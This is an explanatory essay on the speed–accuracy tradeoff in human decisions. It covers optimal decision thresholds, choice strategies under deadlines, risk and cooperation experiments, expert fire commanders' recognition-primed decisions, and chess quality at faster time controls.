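z + D + (D − z)e^(−2az)

Raising z increases the first term but shrinks the last one, which comes from errors. The total is smallest when

e^(2az) − 1 = 2a(D − z)

The equation has to be solved numerically. For D = 1.5 s the best threshold is 0.30 s, with 8.6% errors, and for D = 0.5 s it is 0.16 s, with 21% errors. The best policy therefore leads to more errors when items follow each other faster, because the next chance to score comes sooner after an error.

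If an error also brings a penalty delay, the same equation holds with the penalty added to D. The best threshold is therefore the same for a 2-second wait after every answer as for a half-second wait after every answer plus 1.5 seconds more after each error.

The best decision time is longest for items of middling difficulty. With D at 1.5 s, the best average is 0.03 s for very clear items (a = 100), 0.26 s for hard ones (a = 1) and 0.05 s for nearly hopeless ones (a = 0.1). Clear items need little looking, and looking longer at hopeless ones improves accuracy too little to justify the time. At middling difficulty, the best decider still makes about 18% errors and spends about a fifth of D deciding.

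### How close people come

In 2010, Bogacz and colleagues tested whether people find this threshold. Twenty people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, and another 60 judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a grid. Each correct answer paid one cent, and the top earner in every group of 20 won $100. Blocks lasted a fixed 7 or 4 minutes, so slow answers cost money. Three conditions had a wait of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds between items, and a fourth combined the 0.5-second wait with the 1.5-second penalty.

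People took longer to decide and made fewer errors when the wait was longer, as the theory predicts, but on average their thresholds were too high. The 30% who earned the most came close to the predicted relation between errors and decision time, while some of the lowest earners took about ten times as long as other people. A few people in the asterisk task held a key down, which gave instant answers that were right about half the time. The experimenters then required everyone to release the keys between items.

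The 30% figure needs care because people who set a good threshold earn more, so a group chosen for high earnings will tend to be close to the best threshold. The result shows that some people can find it, but it is weak evidence of how many will.

In 2009, Simen and colleagues tested only nine people but collected more data from each, and found the same pattern. The participants' thresholds rose with the wait and were about right at 2 seconds, but too high at shorter waits.

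Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, suspected that people decide too cautiously when the waits between items are short because the best policy is then hastier than they can or will adopt. They gave 80 students a moving-dots task with 0.8 seconds between items after a correct answer and 2.6 seconds after an error. The students began too cautiously, but after about ten blocks of 60 trials the group average was close to the best threshold. Individuals still varied widely, and about as many were too hasty as too cautious. A model that put everyone at their best threshold fitted worse than one that left the thresholds free.

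*Acquisition of decision making criteria* (Balci, Simen and colleagues, 2010) also found that people became nearly optimal after extensive training. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) reported near-optimal reward rates when people combined evidence from more than one sense. The evidence that people are too cautious is therefore strongest for those who are new to a fast task.

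Several explanations could account for it. People may care more about avoiding errors than the payment scheme warrants. In one version of this idea, the middle 60% of earners in the 2010 experiments behaved as if they lost half a point for each error. People may also judge time poorly. In *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents*, Holmes and Cohen (2014) report that the best-fitting model assumes that people are unsure how long the waits are and protect themselves against the worst case.

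Setting the threshold too high is also safer than setting it too low. With D at 1.5 s, the inspector in the table loses about 3% of the points if the threshold is 0.15 s too high, but about 7% if it is 0.15 s too low. Someone unsure of the best threshold should therefore aim a little above it. Small errors in either direction make little difference. In an example from Holmes and Cohen, a threshold 25% off reduces the reward rate by about 1.3%, which may be too little to justify the mental effort of adjusting it. The experiments do not show how much each explanation contributes.

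### When one answer is much more likely

So far, sound and faulty items have been equally common. In many checking jobs most items are sound, and an inspector who knows this has some evidence before looking. If 9 items in 10 are sound, the odds start at 9 to 1. Edwards showed in 1965 that the best decider gives the likelier answer a head start. Measured in seconds, like the threshold, it is

head start = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2a)

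where p is the share of sound items. With a at 4 and p at 0.9, the head start is 0.27 s. The best threshold for D = 1.5 s is then 0.28 s, so the inspector begins almost at the point of accepting. Bogacz and colleagues compared Edwards's formula with starting points estimated from three earlier experiments, and it fitted people's behaviour better than a rival formula that halves the head start.

If the head start reaches the threshold, the inspector scores most points by accepting every item without looking. The 2006 paper derives the value of D below which this happens:

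critical D = [(2p − 1)/(1 − p) + 2p ln(p/(1 − p))] / (2a)

| Share of sound items | Accept without looking if D is below |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.65 s |
| 90% | 1.5 s |
| 95% | 2.9 s |
| 99% | 13.4 s |

If one item in a hundred is faulty, an inspector who wants only to maximise correct decisions should pass every item without looking, unless more than 13 seconds pass between decisions. This policy misses every fault, but that barely lowers the reward rate because faults are rare.

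### When errors are costly

The reward rate treats an error as a lost point. Edwards also analysed a criterion that gives errors their own price, in which the decider minimises

mean decision time + q × error rate

One error counts as much as q seconds of decision time. With a at 4, raising q from 1 to 10 to 100 seconds lengthens the best average decision time from 0.13 to 0.52 to 0.83 s and cuts errors from 17% to 1.4% to 0.13%. More serious errors justify slower decisions, but the best time grows far more slowly than q. When Busemeyer and Rapoport asked people to minimise a similar combined penalty for time and errors in 1988, the thresholds people used came close to the best ones.

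Later work also finds that people adjust how they decide in response to rewards and penalties. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, larger penalties raised people's thresholds, while larger rewards lowered them. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, people gathered evidence from a budget of 600 steps per block. They earned coins for correct answers, lost coins or steps for errors, and adjusted their decision rules when these payoffs changed.

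The two kinds of error often have different prices. Suppose that 95% of items are sound, D is 1.5 s, rejecting a sound item (a false alarm) costs 1 unit, and accepting a faulty one costs 100. The model gives these results per minute:

| Policy | Items judged | Correct decisions | Missed faults | False alarms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything unseen | 40 | 38 | 2 | 0 | 200 |
| Reject everything unseen | 40 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 38 |
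| Look until the odds are 99 to 1 either way | 34.6 | 34.3 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 33 |
| Look until the odds of soundness reach 999 to 1 or fall to evens | 30.8 | 29.3 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 4 |

Accepting everything gives the highest number of correct decisions but by far the largest loss, larger even than the loss from rejecting everything unseen. An inspector with no time to look should accept only if fewer than one item in 101 is faulty.

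The policy in the last row takes 0.45 s per decision on average, against 0.23 s for the one above it. It also rejects an item as soon as the probability of a fault reaches 50%, because a needless rejection adds little to the loss. It makes nine fewer correct decisions per minute than accepting everything, but its loss is about a fiftieth as large.

Bogacz and colleagues analyse a milder case, in which one kind of correct answer earns a larger reward and errors carry no penalty. The best decider again favours the better-rewarded answer, and gives it without examining the stimulus if D is short enough.

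An engineer can't use these formulas to set the length of a ten-minute review, but she can still ask how common faults are, how much harm a missed one would do, and what else she could do with the time.

### Should people slow down?

People who worry about hasty decisions often say that everyone should slow down. That advice depends on several assumptions.

It assumes that taking more time improves accuracy. This is usually true of one person on one task, but only up to a point, as with Swensson's subject E.K. Extra time also doesn't help someone who has already seen all the evidence.

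The case for slowing down assumes that the gain in accuracy is worth the time. In *Optimal reward-rate in multi-task environments, and its consequences for behavior*, Silva Simões, Pouget and Latham (2022) imagine a choice that pays $1,000 if it is right and $900 if it is wrong. A guess between the two options is worth $950 on average, so looking longer can add at most $50. If another such choice is waiting, it makes sense to guess and move on, whereas someone who has only this one choice and nothing else to do can reasonably look for longer. A defender of slowing down therefore has to show that wrong answers do real harm or that the time has no better use.

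The advice also assumes that people now decide too fast. Most laboratory evidence suggests they decide too slowly, although Evans and colleagues found many individuals who were too hasty. But those experiments rewarded both kinds of correct answer equally, and the only penalty for an error was lost time. A decision threshold that is too high for collecting points can be much too low when missing a fault is a hundred times worse than raising a false alarm. Experiments that only tell people to be both fast and accurate can't show whether they were too slow or too fast because, as *Time-varying decision boundaries* points out, it is unclear what they were trying to optimise.

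Even if all this holds, people should not necessarily slow down on every item. The best decision time is short for both clear and hopeless items, so extra seconds help most on items in between. Someone with an hour to finish a fixed number of items also can't slow down on all of them, and has to take extra time for some items from others.

Beginners have a further reason to take their time. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, rats at first responded too slowly to maximise their immediate reward, but this sped up their learning, and they came close to maximising their total reward over the whole learning period. If people learn in the same way, some of the caution that experimenters have counted as a mistake may increase total reward, though this would not justify the same caution once someone has learned the task.

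## How people change their way of judging when time is short

An inspector who judges whether each item is sound or faulty saves time mainly by deciding on less evidence. Someone choosing among several options, each with several attributes, can also change which facts to look at and how to combine them. These choices take tens of seconds, too long for the drift-diffusion model, so researchers study them by recording what people look at and in what order.

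Researchers have found that people usually adjust to time pressure in three ways. People work faster, use less of the information, or switch to a simpler decision strategy. A decision strategy is the rule a person follows in using information about the options to make a choice.

### Strategies for choosing among several options

*A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) uses the example of choosing among four job candidates. Each candidate has a rating from 2 (poor) to 7 (excellent) on each of three attributes, and each attribute has a weight for its importance.

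| Candidate | Leadership (weight 6) | Creativity (weight 4) | Experience (weight 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 4 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 44 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 66 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 2 | 62 |

The most thorough strategy is to weigh and add everything. The employer multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the products for each candidate and hires C, who has the highest total. A strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another.

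An employer could instead decide on the most important attribute alone. C has the best leadership rating and gets the job again, and the employer never looks at creativity or experience. Psychologists call this the lexicographic rule because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first is the same.

In elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky described in 1972, the employer sets a minimum for each attribute and starts with the most important one. If the minimum for leadership is 5, A and B drop out. If the minimum for creativity is 7, C drops out too, and D gets the job despite having a lower total than C. If the minimum for creativity were 6, the employer would go on to compare C and D on the next attribute.

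A fourth strategy is to add up the ratings and ignore the weights. A and C then tie on 15 points.

### Counting the steps

Bettman and colleagues compare the effort these strategies take by breaking them into elementary steps, such as reading a number or multiplying or comparing two numbers. Weighing and adding everything takes 79 steps for four options with five attributes. The person reads a weight and a rating for each of the 20 combinations of option and attribute (40 reads) and multiplies each pair (20 products). Adding the five products for each option takes 16 additions in total, and finding the highest of the four totals takes three comparisons.

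Choosing by the most important attribute alone takes 16 steps. The person reads the five weights and makes four comparisons to find the largest, then reads the four options' ratings on that attribute and makes three comparisons to find the best.

| Strategy | Reads | Products and additions | Comparisons | Eliminations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh and add everything | 40 | 36 | 3 | 0 | 79 |
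| Add ratings, ignore weights | 20 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 39 |
| Elimination by aspects | 17 | 0 | 13 | 4 | 34 |
| Most important attribute | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 16 |

The figures for elimination by aspects are for a case where two options fail on the first attribute and one more fails on the second. The count is higher if more options survive each test.

The steps in a decision strategy differ in how long they take. Bettman and colleagues trained seven adults to follow each strategy exactly, on a screen that hid every number in a box until the person moved the mouse into it. They estimated that a multiplication took about 2.2 seconds, a read 1.2, an addition 0.8 and a comparison less than 0.1. With four candidates and four attributes, weighing and adding everything took 77.5 seconds on average, adding without weights took 40.5, deciding on the most important attribute took 26.9 and elimination by aspects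 took 26.1. The gap between the slowest and fastest strategies is smaller than the step counts imply, probably because people had to check further attributes when ratings tied.

The software engineer has one minute to compare three versions of a change on four attributes. In this experiment, weighing and adding the ratings for a problem of that size took 64.6 seconds. Participants were given the ratings, but the engineer would have to work hers out from the code.

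Elimination by aspects takes fewer steps than weighing and adding everything, but it led to more mistakes, almost a third of all the errors the seven people made.

### Simple strategies under a deadline

With unlimited time, weighing every attribute of every option and adding up the results gives the best choice by definition, provided the weights are right. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986; journal version 1988), Payne, Bettman and Johnson tested whether this is still the best strategy when time runs out. They programmed a computer to apply ten strategies to random problems with two, five or eight options and as many attributes. In some runs they stopped the computer after 150, 100 or 50 steps.

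If the limit interrupted a strategy based on adding, the computer chose the option with the highest total so far. If it interrupted elimination by aspects or the lexicographic rule, the computer chose at random among the remaining options. The score is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a strategy achieved, so weighing and adding everything without a limit scores 100% and a random pick scores 0%.

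| Strategy | Similar weights, no limit | Similar weights, 50 steps | Unequal weights, no limit | Unequal weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh and add everything | 100% | 28% | 100% | 28% |
| Add ratings, ignore weights | 89% | 72% | 67% | 55% |
| Elimination by aspects | 67% | 49% | 66% | 65% |
| Most important attribute | 69% | 47% | 90% | 59% |

With a limit of 50 steps, the three simple strategies in the table all beat weighing and adding everything. Payne and colleagues tested two other simple strategies, which did not beat it when the weights were unequal. One takes the first option that meets every minimum, and the other compares options in pairs and keeps whichever is better on more attributes. Moving to the next number also counted as a step in the simulation, so weighing and adding took about 400 steps on the largest problems, which had eight options with eight attributes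 each. That is 50 steps per option, so at the limit the computer had a total for only one option and its choice was no better than random.

Elimination by aspects starts by checking one attribute of every option, so a person who is interrupted still knows a little about all of them. Payne and colleagues conclude that under severe time pressure, a quick look at all the options is better than a thorough look at some.

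A person might also eliminate options until three are left, then weigh and add those. Without a limit on steps, this strategy scored 79% to 84% in the conditions in the table and took about two-thirds as many steps as weighing and adding every option. With a limit of 50 steps, it scored only 43% to 48%, worse than elimination by aspects alone, because with a small set of options it amounts to weighing and adding from the start.

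The simulation treats all steps as equally long, which makes weighing and adding look better than it should, since multiplication turned out to be the slowest step. On the other hand, the simulated decider had to go through the options in a fixed order, while a person weighing them could begin with the most promising.

### What hurried people look at

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people change strategy in the way that worked best in the simulation. Sixteen students chose among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs of up to $9.99, and played one of their choices for real money at the end. The probabilities and payoffs were hidden behind boxes like those in the job-candidate experiment. Students in pilot studies had taken about 50 seconds per problem without a time limit, so the researchers limited half of the 40 problems to 15 seconds each.

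The students made all three adjustments. They spent 0.49 seconds on each box instead of 0.67, opened about 17 boxes instead of 35, and gave a slightly larger share of their time to the most likely outcome, 40% instead of 37%.

To detect a change of strategy, the researchers looked at the order in which the students opened the boxes. Someone who weighs and adds tends to look at several facts about the same gamble in a row, while someone who eliminates options tends to compare several gambles on the same outcome. Under the time limit, the order shifted towards the second pattern, and the students divided their time less evenly among the attributes.

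Ten other students had a limit of 25 seconds. They sped up too, from 0.65 to 0.56 seconds a box, but they showed only slight signs of focusing on the most likely outcome and didn't change the order in which they searched. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first try to work faster, then ignore some of the information, and change strategy only if that isn't enough.

The order is plausible, but the evidence for it is a comparison between two small groups. Even at 15 seconds, the shift in the order of the boxes fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and ten students is a small sample for detecting a shift of that size. Rieskamp and Hoffrage (1999) provide better support for a change of strategy. They found that people under time pressure looked up less information and went through it more by attribute than by option.

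Working faster seems to make up for only a small part of the lost time. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which 39 people had 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text while a camera tracked their eyes. They read 166 words a minute when they had 90 seconds and 192 when they had 30, which is 16% faster. At those speeds, they could cover about 249 words in 90 seconds but only 96 in 30. With 30 seconds, they also skipped 39% of the words, compared with 31% with 90 seconds, and went back to earlier words less often.

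Hurried people may also rely on cues in the situation. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) ran four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and pooled them with four pilot experiments. Shorter decision times increased the advantage of action defaults, where the preset choice is to act.

### Risk taking

The information people skip can change what they choose. In *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior* (1981), Ben Zur and Breznitz had 36 people choose between pairs of gambles within 8, 16 or 32 seconds. Both gambles in a pair had the same average payoff, but one had a wider spread of outcomes. People could look up the amount to win, the amount to lose and the probability of each, one at a time. With 32 seconds they preferred to look at the winnings, while under pressure they spent more time on the possible losses. They also took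 less risk with 8 seconds than with 16 or 32.

Later experiments have found that time pressure can either reduce or increase risk taking. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 results from 83 papers with 65,574 participants. Time pressure reduced risk taking in 61.5% of the results and increased it in 38.5%. The tendency towards caution was stronger when people read a description of the risk than when they had learned it from experience, when the outcome was presented as a loss, and when the time limit was ambiguous.

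The effect of time pressure on choices about losses is particularly hard to summarise. *Tempus fugit* reports two experiments in which time pressure made people more cautious about gambles with only losses and had no effect on gambles with only gains. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026) reports that hurried people took more risk when a choice was worded in terms of losses, and less when it was worded in terms of gains. Eye tracking showed that they also searched less and looked more at information that fitted the wording. The two findings may concern different things, since a choice with real losses differs from one merely worded in terms of losses.

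The effect of time pressure also depends on circumstances other than the gamble, such as whether people expect to feel regret. In *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* (2025), people pumped up a simulated balloon that might burst, with or without a 3-second limit on each decision. Time pressure cut the average number of pumps from 7.90 to 5.74 when nothing had prompted them to think about regret. When they expected to feel regret, they were already cautious without the limit, and the average fell only from 5.57 to 5.45. Missing the limit ended the trial, which may account for some of the drop.

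Part of the disagreement may come from noise in people's choices rather than their attitudes to risk. According to the evidence-accumulation models that Dror, Busemeyer and Basola analysed, people in a hurry should take fewer gambles when the risk is low and more when it is high. A lower decision threshold makes choices noisier, which moves any strong tendency to accept or reject a gamble closer to 50/50.

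Suppose a person accepts 90% of good gambles and 10% of bad ones, and under time pressure answers at random a third of the time. She now accepts 77% of the good gambles and 23% of the bad ones, though her attitude to risk has not changed. A researcher who tested only bad gambles would report that time pressure makes people take more risks, and one who tested only good gambles would report that it makes them take fewer.

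### Cooperation and the people who miss the deadline

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued that people tend to cooperate on impulse and become more selfish when they think. They reasoned that cooperation often benefits people in daily life, so it becomes a habit, but if people stop to think, they notice when they could gain by keeping their money. If so, hurried people should be more generous.

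One experiment used a game for four strangers. Each player gets $4 and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with $8. If one player keeps the $4 while the others give theirs, that player ends up with $10 and the others get $6. Some participants had to decide in less than 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Those who had to decide quickly gave a larger share of their $4, by 15.31 percentage points.

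That comparison left out everyone who broke the time rule, about half of the hurried group. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories, following a plan that Rand had helped to design. The hurried group gave 10.37 points more when the same kind of participants were left out, but 0.37 points less when everyone was counted, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

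The results from the laboratory in Copenhagen show how the gap arises.

| Participants counted | Told to decide within 10 seconds | Told to wait 10 seconds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53.5% given (107 people) | 61.0% given (109 people) | −7.5 points |
| Only those who kept to the rule | 73.3% given (42 people) | 60.0% given (100 people) | +13.3 points |

The 65 people who missed the 10-second limit had given about 41% on average. Excluding them removed slow and less generous people from the time-pressure group, while the other group kept nearly everyone, including people who would also have missed the limit. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, but they no longer were after the exclusions, which left only quick people in the time-pressure group.

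Across all 21 laboratories, 65.9% of the hurried group missed the time limit, compared with 7.5% of the group that had to wait. The bias can therefore be large even if the time limit affects no one.

Counting everyone, including those who miss the time limit, also has a weakness. If most people ignore the limit, the comparison measures the effect of telling people to hurry, which may be smaller than the effect of hurrying. Bouwmeester and colleagues accept this, but point out that their data could mask a real effect only if the limit made the people who missed it less generous, by enough to cancel an increase among the others. No evidence suggests that this happened. The simplest remedy is a limit that nearly everyone can meet.

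*Risk, time pressure and selection effects* warns of the same problem in studies of risk and cites a similar observation about bidding in auctions. The problem also affects anyone who measures the quality of hurried decisions using only those made on time. If reviewers tend to run out of time on the hardest cases, the reviews they finish will look better than their work as a whole.

### Why a fast answer need not be an intuitive one

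A quick answer can mean that the choice was easy, although researchers have often read quick answers as intuitive and slow ones as deliberate. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* pooled eight studies with 5,232 participants and separated people who mainly value their own gain from people who also value the gain of others. Selfish people who took longer cooperated more, while prosocial people who took longer cooperated less. Both groups were fastest when they did what they were inclined to do, so speed is better evidence of a lack of conflict than of a cooperative impulse.

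People in a hurry may also look at less information before they choose. *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* (2025) studied money-sharing games in which players could look up the payoffs. In the simplest game, where one person decides alone how to divide a sum, players under tight time limits decided in 1.07 seconds instead of 2.20 and looked up 1.39 pieces of information on average instead of 2.17. Under the tight limits, what they looked at first had more influence on their choice. Two people with the same values can therefore choose differently when hurried because one looked first at her own payoff and the other at her partner's.

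There is little evidence that pushing people to rely on intuition consistently makes them more self-interested or more altruistic. *Altruism, fast and slow?* reviewed 60 experiments with more than 12,000 people in which researchers tried to do this through time pressure or other means, such as a distracting second task. People became more self-interested in 57% of the experiments and more altruistic in 43%, and most of the effects were not statistically significant.

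People can also decide quickly by following a rule they chose deliberately. A manager who always hires the candidate with the best leadership rating needs only a few steps to decide, but may have thought about the rule for years.

### When hurry does little harm

In the simulations, time pressure lowered scores least when one attribute mattered much more than the others. With such unequal weights, deciding on that attribute alone scored 90% both without a time limit and with a limit of 100 steps. Under that limit, the score for weighing and adding all the attributes fell to 80%.

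Time pressure did the most harm when the attributes were about equally important and every option had some advantage over each of the others. A 50-step limit then cut the score for weighing and adding from 100% to 12%, and no other strategy scored above 48%. A person in that position has to make trade-offs, and no shortcut replaces them. If one option is better than the rest on nearly everything, most shortcuts will find it.

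Practice also helps. In the first half of the experiment with the 15-second limit, the students scored 33% under time pressure on a similar scale and 63% without it. In the second half, they scored 63% under time pressure and 61% without it. They had no more time than before and opened about as many boxes, so they must have made better use of what they saw. But the scale is based on average payoffs, so a student who sensibly preferred a safer gamble would score as less accurate.

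The students improved within a session of less than an hour, on problems that all had the same layout, so their gains might not carry over to a task in which the important attributes change from case to case. Longer experience in a single field also offers some protection against time pressure. In *The impact of time pressure on decision-making and visual search characteristics* (2025), time pressure made both expert and novice basketball players less accurate, but the experts remained relatively accurate.

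## How experts decide fast

People in those experiments chose from options the experimenter gave them. A fire commander arriving at a burning building has no such list and may have half a minute to decide. Researchers in naturalistic decision-making study how experienced people decide in their own work, where time is short, goals are unclear, the situation keeps changing and mistakes do real harm.

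In a talk to wildland firefighters, Gary Klein, one of the founders of naturalistic decision making, explained why the field left the laboratory (Klein, 1995, *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*). He said sponsors such as NASA and the US military had paid for decision aids based on the textbook procedure of listing the options, then weighing and adding everything. By his account, the aids failed in practice because people under time pressure had neither the time nor the information to work through them. Laboratory studies were little help, since most gave students clear goals and ample time. Klein was arguing for his own approach, but the sponsors also complained about the aids.

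### The fireground study

The US Army wanted to know how people decide in real emergencies, and Klein thought city firefighters would be a good example. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. The officers had served for 12 to 37 years, 23 on average.

Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked about each point where the officer could have acted differently. They first looked for signs that the officer had deliberately compared options, and looked for another explanation only when they found none.

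Most commanders didn't compare options at all, although the interviewers had expected them to compare just two at a time because they had no time for a full list. Many said that they had not made decisions. To confirm that a choice had existed, the interviewers often had to suggest an alternative, such as something a foolish novice might try.

| How the commander settled the matter | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
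|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar situation and acted on it | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Consciously compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Fire commanders recognised the situation at 81% of the decision points and compared options at fewer than 12%. By their own estimates, they made 78% of the decisions in under a minute. At 61% of the decision points, either someone's life was in danger or the fire was about to get out of control.

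The firefighters at the pumping station fire lacked the experience to decide fast. An oil tank ruptured in midwinter, and crews from six small towns faced a wall of flame over 50 feet high, with no water on the site. None of them had seen anything like it. They argued for two days over what to do and took the third day off to plan. The commander said, "our heads were like stone." Then they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what was needed.

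### How a recognition-primed decision works

Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In the model, the commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, the type of building and the way the fire is moving, and matches them to a type of situation known from experience. A commander who recognises the type knows at the same time which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what one usually does.

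In the simplest case, the commander then takes the usual action. One officer sent a crew with a hose into a burning house. When interviewers asked why he had not sprayed water through the back windows, he explained that this would have driven the fire further into the house. He had not considered spraying through the windows at the time.

In the model, commanders reassess what kind of situation they are in when events don't match their expectations. Another officer led his crew into a house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed a mismatch, since a fire that hot should be loud and should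 shrink when water hits it.

A commander who doubts an action and has a little time imagines carrying it out first. For example, a rescue officer reached a wrecked car with an unconscious driver trapped behind doors that would not open. His crew called for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool. He noticed that the crash had already severed the roof supports, and he pictured his crew pushing the roof off, turning the driver and supporting his back. He went through the plan in his mind at least twice, found no problem and ordered it done.

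A commander who foresees a problem with the imagined action adjusts it, or rejects it and considers the next one that comes to mind. A rescue from a highway overpass illustrates this. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and turning her over would have put everyone in danger. He rejected a strap for the same reason and could not find a simple way to use it differently. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters wear on ladders, which fasten from the back, and called for one. He considered these four ideas one after another in less than a minute.

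### What experience saves and what it costs

People normally take longer to react when there are more possible signals, and longer to choose when there are more options to compare. Novices who are short of time can switch to simpler rules, but most of those rules still involve considering several options. A commander who recognises the situation starts with one option, so the number of alternatives hardly affects how long the decision takes.

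Suppose each option that comes to mind has the same chance of being good enough. If that chance is 80%, the commander considers 1.25 options on average, and if it is 50%, two. The average is the same whether ten actions are possible or a thousand. Experience helps by making the first option more likely to work.

With this method, the commander can miss a better option because he stops at the first one that will do, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. On the overpass, the ladder belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He hadn't thought of it because firefighters no longer saw rope as a main rescue tool.

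Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of under a minute also exclude the time spent working out what was going on, because they asked how long it took to choose an action. Firefighters call that work the size-up, and it has its own speed–accuracy tradeoff. Recognition makes choosing an action quick, but the commander still has to decide when to stop looking. At one factory fire, the commander stopped his walk around the building as soon as he saw flames coming through a wall, and ordered the hoses there. At a restaurant fire, another commander went down to the basement alone to look before he called for a hose. He then had to find his way back, climb several flights of stairs and lead the crew down while the fire kept burning.

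### How far to trust the interviews

The study relies on people's memories of their own thinking, and psychologists have long disputed whether such reports are reliable. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people did not know what had influenced their behaviour. Klein and colleagues reply that they asked officers what they saw, heard and thought at particular moments, and avoided asking why they acted because that invites guesswork. Officers who wanted to please the interviewers would also have reported comparing options, since the questions pushed them that way, but they insisted that they had not. The researchers also chose difficult incidents, which should have led officers to compare options more than usual.

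Given these replies, commanders were probably rarely aware of comparing options, but they may have compared them without noticing. Several responses could have competed within a second or so, as in the race model of Usher and colleagues, and the commander would still report that only one option had come to mind.

The coding is another weak point. Klein and colleagues inferred many of the alternatives and most of the time pressure, and did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. They describe the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not firm evidence for the model.

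They also chose officers mostly for their rank and years of service. Klein and MacGregor (1988) themselves warn in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* that these are not always good signs of skill, and that the best people may be too busy for a long interview or dislike talking about their work.

The largest gap is that nobody scored the decisions, because Klein and colleagues were studying how commanders decided, not whether they were right. Klein later searched a database for poor decisions and found 25. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause, followed by lack of timely information. This fits the model, but a small set of decisions already labelled poor cannot show how often experienced people go wrong when they decide fast. A better test needs a task in which every choice can be scored.

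### Chess with less time

Chess is such a task. If strong players mostly recognise good moves, their play should get only slightly worse when they have less time to think ahead. It should also suffer less than the play of weak players, who have fewer patterns to recognise.

Recognition clearly matters when experts decide fast. In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud over positions, and concluded that world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* cites this and later evidence on how much play suffers when time is short.

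In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall had two grandmasters rate moves from fast and normal chess games by eye, and judged that quality fell only slightly in the fast games. The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst objected in 2003 that these ratings did not distinguish masters from class B players, who are ordinary club players, even in normal games. Ratings that miss so large a difference in skill could easily miss the effect of time pressure.

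Chabris and Hearst used a computer program to compare blunders in top grandmasters' games from six tournaments in Monaco with those in slower games between the same players. They counted a move as a blunder if the program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move.

| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
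| Rapid, without sight of the board | Under 30 seconds | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst call the decline in play from classical to rapid chess substantial. Gobet disagrees, based on the same data. With about a sixth of the time, players made 36.5% more blunders, and he would expect a far larger increase if thinking ahead were the main source of their skill. In games of 40 moves, the rate rises from one blunder every five games to one every three or four.

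Gobet also points out that counting blunders misses small errors, which together lose top players more games than blunders do. Measures that include small errors show a larger loss. Regan (2024), in *Time and Difficulty*, compares players' moves with a chess program's evaluations and converts the result into a chess rating. On that scale, a good club player is rated about 1600, a master 2200 and a world championship contender 2800.

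| Type of game | Time for 60 moves | Average per move | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150 minutes | 150 seconds | None (baseline) |
| Rapid | 25 minutes | 25 seconds | 240 points |
| Blitz | 5 minutes | 5 seconds | 575 points |

By the usual rating formula, a player with the standard time limit would score about 80% against an equal who played at rapid quality, and about 96% against one who played at blitz quality. If time pressure lowers playing strength equally at every level, a master at blitz plays like a good club player with plenty of time, and a championship contender at blitz still plays like a master. As with simpler tasks, the losses grow faster as time gets shorter. Each halving of the time lowers playing strength by around 90 rating points between standard and rapid games, and by around 145 between rapid and blitz.

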